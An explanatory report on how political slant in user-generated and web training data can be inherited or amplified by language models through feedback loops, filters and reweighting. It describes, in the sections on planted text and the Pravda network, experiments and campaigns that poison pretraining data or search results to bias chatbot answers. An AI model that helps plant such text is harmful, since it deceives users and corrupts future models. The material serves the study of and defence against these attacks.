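# Feedback Loops in Training on User-Generated Data: How Political Slant Can Be Amplified in Language Models

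## What the feedback loop is and where user data enters training

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast collection of writing which words tend to follow which, then produces text word by word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models. People supply much of the training data through their posts on public sites, their questions to chatbots and their ratings of the answers. But chatbots wrote some of what people now post. A feedback loop exists when a model's outputs affect the data used to train a later model. Any political slant in the text can pass from one model to the next through this loop, and it may weaken, strengthen or stay the same.

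Suppose several thousand people argue about rent control on a public forum. A company copies the forum along with many other pages, removes spam, duplicates and whatever it considers abusive, and trains a model on the rest. Months later, a student asks the company's chatbot for a short piece on rent control, gets two drafts, clicks on the better one, edits it lightly and posts it on a blog. The company stores the click. The next time it collects web pages, it also copies the blog post, and nothing on the page shows that a model wrote most of it. The next model trains on the old forum posts, some new ones, the click and the blog post.

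Taori and Hashimoto (2022) described the same loop for photo tagging in *Data Feedback Loops*. Some users tag their photos by hand, and others accept the tags a model suggests. Both kinds of tagged photos end up online, and the developer scrapes them all to train the next tagger. If the first tagger tends to label female doctors as nurses, its mistakes enter the new training data as though people had made them. Before this paper, Google researchers had already begun to watermark the output of their translation system to avoid training it on its own translations.

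### The stages of training and what enters at each

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates it with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are close to random at first, but training slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, after each attempt, and the guesses improve over millions of sentences. Because several endings are plausible ("right", "around", "back"), the model learns a probability for each. Likewise, the probabilities of "necessary" and "unfair" after "Rent control is" depend on how often, and in what contexts, people wrote one or the other.

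Public posts enter at this stage. OpenAI lists forums, blogs and posts among its sources. The social network X may share public posts and data on other users' reactions to them, such as reposts, with Elon Musk's company xAI to train its chatbot Grok.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, since it may well answer a question with more questions. Post-training trains it to reply. One part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts words, but on a much smaller set of example dialogues that it is meant to imitate. Somebody has to produce these examples. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a portion of the chats with Gemini, judge the responses and suggest better ones, which Google's models learn from.

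Chat transcripts are well suited to fine-tuning because they contain the questions people really ask. They also contain the model's replies, so a company that trains on whole transcripts feeds the model's output back into training without it first passing through the web. It is hard to tell from outside how often this happens. OpenAI discloses only that it may use different types of information at different stages, and X mentions using Grok conversations to "train and fine-tune".

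The other main part of post-training is preference training. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Many thousands of these choices make up the preference data, from which a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer a judge would favour. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly and less likely to give those that score poorly. Users' ratings and choices, such as the student's click, enter training at this stage. The judge may also be a model. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes a "constitution", a list of written principles that guides its Claude models in judging outputs. One principle is to prefer the response most respectful of everyone's privacy.

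Republished model output enters the next round of pre-training along with public posts. Companies also generate training text deliberately, and OpenAI reports a growing use of such synthetic data, partly to fill gaps where existing data are sparse or unbalanced. This text reaches training without passing through users, but it can also carry a political slant or be written to offset one.

### What the companies use and what users can refuse

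OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all train on public text, and the people who wrote it often have little say. On the open web, site owners decide and can use a robots.txt file to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay away. Meta and X hold their users' posts and could ask the writers directly. X uses posts by default, but an inquiry by the Swiss data protection authority (FDPIC) established that it has let users opt out since July 2024. Posts from private accounts are also excluded from training.

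Whether people can object to Meta training AI on their posts depends on where they live. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on the public posts and comments of adults in the EU, who may object. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026) tried the settings in October 2026 and found that the option to object appeared through a London connection but not an American one. PolitiFact reported in 2025 that American users cannot opt out, though their private messages are not used for training. New commercial terms would also have let Meta use content from websites that businesses connect to their accounts, but protests led it to pause them in early November 2026, and the older terms remain in force. By the time of the pause, a Norwegian court had suspended the new terms and the British competition authority had promised an investigation,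 as Cole (2026) reported in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*.

Training on chats is usually the default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, an analysis of the privacy policies of six American developers, found that all six appear to train on users' conversations unless the user objects. OpenAI does not train on business customers' content unless they opt in, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, sharing is on by default, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. The table gives the terms for individual users from June to November 2026, except that Meta's own statement about chats dates from April 2025.

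| Company | Chats that may go into training | How a user refuses | What the refusal leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, by default | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" | Covers new conversations only |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, where the user allows it | Privacy settings | Chats flagged for safety review may still train safety models |
| Google | Gemini chats while "Keep activity" is on | Turn the setting off, or use a temporary chat | Google may still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services |
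| Meta | Questions and requests to Meta AI | Objection form in the EU and UK | Cole found no such option from a US location |
| xAI, through X | Conversations with Grok on X | Switch under "Data sharing and personalization" | X features that run on Grok, such as recommendations, still learn from use |

For Grok outside X, xAI's terms also give logged-in users a choice, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, which recorded them in November 2026.

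These arrangements change quickly. In the summer of 2026 Google told users that it would begin training on their activity in Search, Maps, Translate, News and several other services, and anyone who refused lost their search history, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Google to stop blocking search history*. On 30 November Google backed down and announced, in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026), a setting that will let users keep their history and withhold it from training. According to McNeal (2026), in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*, the setting will arrive over the coming months and the Gemini app will get a similar one. How long companies store data also matters for the feedback loop. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* applies the same period to ratings.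 One conversation could therefore be used to train several successive models.

Ratings are an exception to these opt-outs. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out gives one answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, the entire conversation becomes available for training. X applies the same rule to Grok. At Google, feedback sent with "Keep activity" off includes up to 24 hours of chats as context, and Anthropic treats feedback as separate grounds for using the material. People who have opted out therefore still contribute training data when they rate answers that pleased or annoyed them, and these ratings are unlikely to match the opinions of users as a whole.

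Users' training settings do not cover output that they republish on the web. OpenAI lists filters for hate speech, adult content, sites that compile personal information, and spam, but not for text written by a model. Someone can switch off training, ask ChatGPT for an essay, and post it on a public blog, where OpenAI and its competitors can collect it for training.

### Slant, inheritance, amplification and drift

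Slant here means a systematic lean in a body of text or a model's answers towards one side of political disputes, relative to a stated reference point. Suppose that 55% of the political statements in a training set lean left and 45% lean right, and take an even split as the reference (a choice that would need defending in any real measurement). The data then slant left by 10 percentage points, 55 minus 45. Three companies each train a model on these data.

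The first model's political statements are 55% left, which is inheritance because the output has the same slant as the training data. The second model's are 50% left, so the slant has disappeared. The third model's are 65% left and 35% right, a slant of 30 points, three times that of its data. This is amplification, a term that covers both output with more slant than the data behind it and slant that grows from one model generation to the next.

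Someone who tests only the third model and measures 65% left cannot tell whether it amplified data that were 55% left or reproduced data that were 65% left. Telling these apart requires knowing the training data, which companies rarely publish.

Drift is any change in slant between successive versions of a model, whatever the cause. If the third company's next version, trained on the same data, comes out at 58% left, the model has drifted to the right, although both versions amplify the slant in the data. The cause could be a new filter, different instructions to the raters, a management decision or a feedback loop, and a changed score does not show which.

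The 55% figure is only an illustration. The arithmetic would be the same if left and right were swapped, since none of the mechanisms depends on which side has the majority. The two labels also simplify a much wider range of views. A person can want higher taxes and less immigration, and a body of text can lean left on one of these issues and right on the other.

What happens when the output goes back in? Taori and Hashimoto write the loop as a rule for how the data grow:

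data in round *t* = data in round *t* − 1, plus *m* new examples from people, plus *k* examples from the latest model.

The next model trains on the whole pool. Amplification is the gap between the average bias of the original human data and that of the current model's output. Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 human texts, 55% of them left-leaning, *m* and *k* are both 500, and, for simplicity, every model's output is ten points further left than its training data. The first model's output is then 65% left-leaning. The pool now contains 550 left-leaning texts from the original data, 275 from new human texts and 325 from the model, which makes 1,150 out of 2,000, or 57.5%. The second model's output is therefore 67.5% left-leaning, and after another round the pool reaches 58.75%. Over many more rounds, the pool approaches 65% and the output 75%. They level off there because the new human texts,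 still 55% left-leaning, and the model's texts, at 75%, average 65%, the same as the pool.

The assumption of ten points a round is arbitrary, and a model that reproduced its data exactly would keep the pool at 55% indefinitely. A loop amplifies slant only if something in it adds slant, which can happen in five places. Filtering can add slant before training starts if its rules discard a larger share of one side's writing than of the other's. Generation can add slant when a model always gives its most likely answer, because it then expresses the majority view more often than that view appears in the data. Retraining carries this increase into the next model's data, along with the loss of variety that researchers call model collapse. User selection adds slant if people upvote and republish the answers they already agree with. Finally, people's own writing may shift after they have read enough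 of the model's output.

Taori and Hashimoto's rule leaves out the fifth, because under that rule people keep producing the original mix whatever the models do. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) focus on it in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. A user picks up an opinion from a chatbot and repeats it, the developer records it as an independent human preference, and the next model learns it with more apparent support than before. In logs of real conversations, the researchers found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions came out, though in some cases diversity rose over time. The drops are consistent with a loop in which models influence what people think, but they do not show a political direction, because a population can lose variety without moving left or right.

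## Political slant in human-written training text

The worked example above assumed that 55% of the human texts lean left. A few developers publish their training data, so the actual texts can be counted. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) counted the political texts in six of these datasets and found more left-leaning than right-leaning texts in all six.

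### Counting the political texts

The datasets belong to three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Many open models train on the same few web collections, so the researchers picked three that share none, to avoid mistaking one collection's slant for a general pattern. Only OLMo 3 came with both pre-training and post-training data. Its pre-training begins with Dolma 3, a broad web collection, and ends with Dolmino 3, a smaller set that its developers filtered more strictly. Its post-training uses a set of example dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, and a set of preference data.

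Ceron and colleagues sampled the large sets at random and excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, leaving about 1.4 million documents. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral, and Gemma settled disagreements. The researchers instructed the models to consider a text's wording (a writer who says "death tax" for "estate tax" probably leans right), its policy positions, and what it covers or omits. The "neutral" label includes balanced and centrist texts as well as the large number that have nothing to do with politics.

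| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left texts per right text | Slant, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pre-training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 44 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 39 |
| Dolma 3 | Main pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 28 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 25 |
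| Fine-tuning set | Example dialogues for OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 73 |
| Preference set | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 63 |

The last column converts the ratios into the measure from the worked example. Of Dolma's political documents, 64% lean left and 36% lean right. The slant is the difference, 28 points, which is nearly three times the slant in the example.

Political texts make up only 5.4% of the pre-training sets on average and 2.46% of the two post-training sets, which train OLMo 3 to behave as an assistant. The political text in post-training is lopsided, with about one fine-tuning document in 280 leaning right. Post-training sets often include answers written by models, so the two post-training ratios may not reflect human writing alone.

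Dolmino is slightly less skewed than Dolma (95% intervals of 1.59 to 1.73 and 1.73 to 1.82, respectively), although its developers curated it more heavily. This comparison does not support the view that quality filters push a collection leftwards. However, the gap is small, and the two sets differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the effects of sources and filters need separate tests.

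The two models that labelled the texts missed a larger share of left-leaning texts than of right-leaning ones. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated, they recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, often labelling the others neutral. On 145 political documents from Dolma itself, they recognised 89% and 81% respectively. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text are therefore probably higher than those in the table. Correcting for the missed texts alone would raise Dolma's ratio from 1.77 to about 1.9 using the error rates from Dolma, or to 2.25 using those from the news articles.

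Better recognition of political leaning would not solve two problems with the labels. The instructions equated left with Democratic or progressive views and right with Republican or conservative ones, which fits British or Indian texts badly. The labels also do not separate opinion from fact, so a text may be labelled as leaning one way because it reports facts that are awkward for the other side. Ceron and colleagues leave the relation between political leaning and fact to later work, and they do not argue that a training set should be split evenly between left and right.

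Another check, based on the web addresses of news outlets, showed the same imbalance in the three datasets that record addresses. This check is weaker than it sounds because it covered only documents that the two models had already labelled left or right, and because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list counted as left-leaning.

### Whether models take over the slant

To compare the datasets with the models trained on them, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues, among them migration, social welfare, environmental protection, and law and order. For the datasets, another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document supported or opposed a given policy. With *S* documents in support and *O* opposed, the score is

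stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*).

If 60 documents favour a stricter migration policy and 40 oppose it, the stance is 0.2 on a scale from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). To measure the models' stances, the researchers put 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires to each model in many wordings and averaged the answers.

Ceron and colleagues then calculated the correlation between a dataset's eight scores and those of the model trained on it. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly from issue to issue, and 0 means no linear relation. The average correlation over seven pairs of model and dataset was 0.88. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the versions of OLMo 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2, and only 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, since the interval around it runs from −0.09 to 0.93 and so includes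 0. Ceron and colleagues attribute this result to Pythia's many invalid answers. Pythia has had no post-training, and models without it follow questionnaires poorly.

The OLMo 3 results suggest that the pattern forms early. Before any post-training, the model's stances already correlated with those in Dolma at 0.92, and after fine-tuning they correlated with those in the fine-tuning data at 0.96. The fine-tuning data leaned the same way as the pre-training data but more strongly, and the difference was significant on five of the eight issues.

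The 0.88 figure is limited evidence because each correlation is based on only eight points, and five of the seven pairs involve versions of the same model. The stances in the pre-training sets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match Dolma about as well as they match its own training data. This makes it hard to trace a model's views to the particular text it was trained on.

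A more important limit for feedback loops is that correlation ignores scale. A model that doubled or halved every stance in its data would still correlate with them perfectly. The 0.88 correlation is therefore compatible with a model inheriting, amplifying or weakening the slant in its data.

Ceron and colleagues warn that their result is an association and does not establish that changing the data would shift a model in proportion. They cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found a strong correlation between training text and models' opinions on US Supreme Court cases, but the same warning applies to that finding.

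To show that slanted text causes slanted answers, researchers have to change the text, keep the rest of the training fixed and compare the answers. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, giving existing models further training on partisan news and social media. According to the summary by Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, the models took on the leanings of the text, and these leanings affected practical tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning instead in *How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* Li and colleagues report that even a small amount of ideologically slanted example data moved a model's positions, and that the shift spread to other topics. OLMo 3's lopsided fine-tuning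 set may therefore matter even though so little of it is political.

### Text written under state control

Waight, Yang and colleagues reported a larger experiment in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. The slant they studied runs for or against a government, so it does not map onto left and right. They gathered two kinds of text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official doctrine.

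The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen relatively little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- random Chinese web pages, with the known state material removed

Every copy then went through the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each copy and the original 144 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and recorded which gave the answer more favourable to the government. If the extra training had no effect, the copy would give the more favourable answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it did so almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese.

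Training on any of the three sets shifted the model in the government's favour, even the random web pages, so part of the shift may come from Chinese text in general. The scripted articles shifted it most. The unscripted articles covered similar events at similar times, so the difference between the scripted and unscripted sets is the best evidence that the official wording itself had an effect. For example, when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on random web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democratic country.

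The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The experiment also put the new documents at the end of pre-training, and the researchers caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that models respond more strongly to text they have seen recently. A commercial model is trained on the same articles scattered through far more text. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in any product.

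In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents that share long passages with the state material. These documents make up 1.64% of the total and outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other parts of the web, where the same wording had spread.

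Li and colleagues instead counted pages by the web addresses of state media outlets, and found that these outlets supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, a different web collection. This is consistent with the earlier result, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, although the collections and definitions differ. If the agreement is not a coincidence, a developer who blocks state outlets by address will miss most of the text that originated with them.

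State media make up a far larger share of web pages in some smaller languages than in English. Their share is 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% in English. These figures include independent public broadcasters, which account for all of the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk. Outlets under state editorial control supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, and the US government's foreign broadcasters had only just moved into the controlled group. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

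The last and steepest part of that rise, from late 2024, came from a several-fold fall in the number of pages from independent outlets, while the number from controlled outlets changed little. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to publishers blocking web crawlers. A collection can therefore acquire a slant because one group of writers withdraws, even if nobody writes more slanted text.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training sets, so the evidence about their models is indirect. Waight and colleagues gave several of the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed common phrases from the Chinese web no more often, which suggests that the state material was in their training data. The researchers then asked models the same political questions in Chinese and in English.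 Nine assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs. The figure was 52.8% for questions about other matters, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research.

The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared answers in English and in the local language for 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was more favourable to those in power than its English answer 75% of the time for countries with the least press freedom, and 54% of the time for those with the most. The models tested are now old, but the researchers report in Good Authority that they found the same relation when they repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5.

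Press freedom, however, correlates with many other things. People under an authoritarian government may praise it out of conviction or keep quiet out of fear, and either would tilt the local web in its favor even if the government scripted no articles. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six studies, taken alone, allows a more innocent explanation, so they base their argument on how the studies fit together. The training experiment makes that argument persuasive because it is the only study in which they controlled the text. They have no evidence that governments wrote any of this material with language models in mind.

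### Text planted for models to collect

Other people also write text to influence language models, or could. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would survive into a training set. They added simulated comments to stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4% of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that planted comments could reach a training set through about 0.13% of the archive's pages. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a training dataset.

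The estimate is a kind of upper bound, because it assumes that someone tries every page. It also depends on one published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Genuine comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so ordinary readers' comments on articles also reach training sets.

Graf and colleagues tested how such text affects a model. They trained small models from scratch, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, and added comments to the training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The figures below are for the largest model.

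| Share of training text planted | After pre-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

When planted text made up one word in 100,000 of the training text, it shifted the model by 11.2 points. A hundred times as much planted text produced less than twice that shift. But fine-tuning on ordinary dialogues with no planted text removed most of the shift. The largest model retained less than 15% of it, while the smallest, with 65 million parameters, retained about 40%.

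These figures may not apply to politics. Few web pages compare Boeing with Airbus, so a handful of comments may face little competing text, while any training set contains a great many arguments about abortion or taxes. The reassuring result for fine-tuning may not apply either. There was no reason for Graf and colleagues' dialogues to favour either company, whereas OLMo 3's fine-tuning set leans the same way as its pre-training data and more strongly, so fine-tuning of that kind would probably not remove the slant.

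### The Pravda network, and text that arrives by live search

The best-known suspected attempt to plant political text is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Meduza (2025) reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that it was probably aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

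A chatbot could have produced those answers in two ways. It may have learned a claim in training, in which case the claim stays in its parameters until the developer trains the model again. Or it may have searched the web when the user asked and drawn on a Pravda page. A link to a Pravda page in the answer suggests a live search. Searching doesn't change the model, and the claim disappears from later answers if the page drops out of the search results. Only claims learned in training are part of the slant a model inherits from its data.

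For their own test in April 2025, described in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly while casting doubt on the story. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

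All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except unreliable pages, and conclude that there is little sign of successful manipulation. The first conclusion is convincing, but the test doesn't fully support the second, because a propagandist can fill a void on purpose and because answers from chatbots with search switched on reveal little about their training data. A cleaner test would compare models trained before and after the Pravda network's articles appeared, with search switched off.

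Later audits have produced much higher numbers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage. With live search, the two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their answers (128 per model). The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims from another Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

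The rates of 5%, 17%, 33% and 70% do not contradict each other, because the audits used different questions and counted different things. A researcher who asks about subjects that only Kremlin-aligned sites cover will find chatbots that rely on those sites. None of the four figures estimates how often an ordinary user gets such an answer or isolates the effect of training.

There is better evidence that people intend to influence chatbots than that they succeed. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. They describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through networks of reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the plan for Germany alone called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three Wikipedia-like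 sites aimed at Armenia went online before the hosting company blocked them.

Live search can tilt answers even when no one is trying to deceive. Li and colleagues gave four models articles to consult and asked them which country owns each of 251 disputed territories. Wikipedia articles brought the answers closer to Wikipedia's account in seven of eight set-ups. Articles from state media moved them further from that account in eight of sixteen set-ups and closer in two. The answers also shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the model was given, most of all when the articles came from that country's English-language output for foreigners.

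The language of a question affects which pages a chatbot finds. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined seven AI systems and found no general preference for state media after adjusting for each outlet's traffic. But when users in 16 countries asked in the national language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. A chatbot with search may therefore sound friendlier to a government in the local language because of the pages it retrieved, regardless of its training data, so audits that compare languages need to record whether search was on.

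The two routes can also combine. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (March 2025) documented links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia's source notes and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data. Removing those sites does not remove their claims from Wikipedia articles or users' posts that repeat them, including posts in which users republish what a chatbot found by live search, because these pages have different addresses.

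## How filtering and reweighting change the political mix

Developers can remove a propaganda network's sites from their data by hand, but automatic filters work on the whole web, and most of what a crawler collects never reaches a model. For one experiment in *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) started with 1.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Simple rules and the removal of duplicates left 200 billion, and a quality filter then picked 29 billion of these, less than 2% of the original. If the text the filters keep leans differently from the text they remove, the model learns from a political mix that differs from what people wrote, perhaps without anyone intending it.

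### The steps between the crawl and the model

Developers combine several kinds of filter, and each could treat the two political sides unequally.

| Step | How it works | How it could favour one side |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rules | Drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols | One side posts more short comments, the other more long articles |
| Word lists | Drop text that contains a listed word | Listed words turn up in serious writing on sex, race or religion |
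| Site blocklists | Drop every page from listed addresses | The people who compile the list misjudge one side's sites |
| Toxicity classifiers | Drop text that a small model scores as hateful or abusive | One side's arguments use angrier language |
| Quality classifiers | Keep pages that resemble a "good" reference collection | The reference collection leans, or covers one side's subjects |
| Removal of duplicates | Keep one copy of text that appears many times | Many sites reprint one side's columns |
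| Source weights | Repeat favoured sources and thin out others | The favoured sources lean |

The last column lists possibilities, most of which have not been measured, partly because of secrecy. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that some, including those on GPT-4, Claude and Grok-2, did not mention how the developers filtered harmful text.

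The steps also differ greatly in how much they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one deleted. Three toxicity classifiers deleted less than 1% of these mentions. A widely used list of obscene words deleted between 1.6% and 4.2%, depending on the gender and origin of the people named. Two quality classifiers deleted between 11% and 45%.

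### How a filter changes the odds

The effect of any filter on the political mix depends on two numbers: the share of left-leaning texts it keeps and the share of right-leaning texts it keeps. The rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of left-leaning texts per right-leaning text:

odds after the filter = odds before × (keep rate for left-leaning texts / keep rate for right-leaning texts).

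Suppose a dataset has 100,000 political texts, 55,000 leaning left and 45,000 leaning right, a left-to-right ratio of 1.22. A filter keeps 30% of the left-leaning texts and 20% of the right-leaning ones, which leaves 16,500 and 9,000. The left-leaning share rises from 55% to 64.7%. The ratio rises by half, to 1.83, because the filter keeps left-leaning texts at 1.5 times the rate of right-leaning ones. A second filter with the same rates leaves 4,950 and 1,800 texts, or 73.3% left-leaning. The gap between the left and right shares has then grown from 10 percentage points to 29 and then to 47, before any model is trained on the data.

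The second step assumes that the second filter is as selective with the texts that pass the first filter as the first was with the raw texts. If both filters select for the same feature, such as a formal style, the first will already have removed most of the informal texts, and the second may treat the remaining texts almost equally.

A filter that keeps the same percentage of left-leaning and right-leaning texts doesn't change the political mix, however much it discards. If it keeps 1% of 55,000 left-leaning and 45,000 right-leaning texts, 550 and 450 remain, and the left-leaning share is still 55%. The amount of text a filter discards is therefore not enough to tell whether it changes the political slant.

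A filter's severity also matters because the shift depends on the ratio of the keep rates, not the difference between them. Keep rates of 30% and 20% raise the left-leaning share from 55% to 64.7%, while keep rates of 90% and 80%, also ten points apart, raise it only to 57.9%. A toxicity classifier that removes at most 1% of either side's texts can multiply the odds by no more than about 1.01, which would move 55% to 55.2%. It could still have a larger effect on political text, because arguments about race or abortion contain more of the words it responds to than product reviews do. But at the removal rates that Stranisci and Hardmeier measured, quality classifiers could shift the mix far more.

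Source weights follow the same formula, except that the average number of times a text appears in training replaces the keep rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 political texts come from a favoured source, and that 70 of these lean left and 30 right. The other 900 divide into 480 and 420, so the whole pool is again 55% left. If the developer uses the favoured source four times, training contains 280 + 480 = 760 left-leaning texts and 120 + 420 = 540 right-leaning ones, or 58.5% left. The average left-leaning text now appears 1.38 times and the average right-leaning text 1.2 times, so the odds that a text leans left are multiplied by the ratio of the two, 1.15. Deliberate rebalancing uses the same arithmetic in reverse.

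Developers seldom choose weights with politics in mind. Wettig and colleagues, for instance, searched for the mix of subjects that would most improve scores on two standard tests, and let any subject grow to up to 6.5 times its natural share. The mix for one test had much more science, history and health, while the mix for the other had more on homes, hobbies and fashion. Any effect of these changes on the political balance would be unintended.

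### What quality classifiers select

OpenAI described the quality classifier for GPT-3 (2020) in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues did so in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), the founding study of whose writing such filters let through. They trained a classifier to distinguish "good" text from random Common Crawl pages. The "good" text was equal parts Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Using only the words and pairs of words in each text, the classifier sorted new texts correctly 92% of the time.

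The classifier's reference collection may have a political slant. The largest contributors to OpenWebText are the BBC, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, and 1% of its sites supply 75% of its documents. In 2016, 43% of Reddit's users described themselves as liberal and 19% as conservative. However, a classifier that compares vocabulary doesn't necessarily pass on that slant, so the researchers had to test whether this one did.

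To compare texts of a single kind by writers from very different places, they collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched them to census and school data. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each factor had a modest effect on its own. The average score rose by about one point out of 100 with each doubling of local home values, each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, or each 14-percentage-point increase in the share of the population living in urban areas. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

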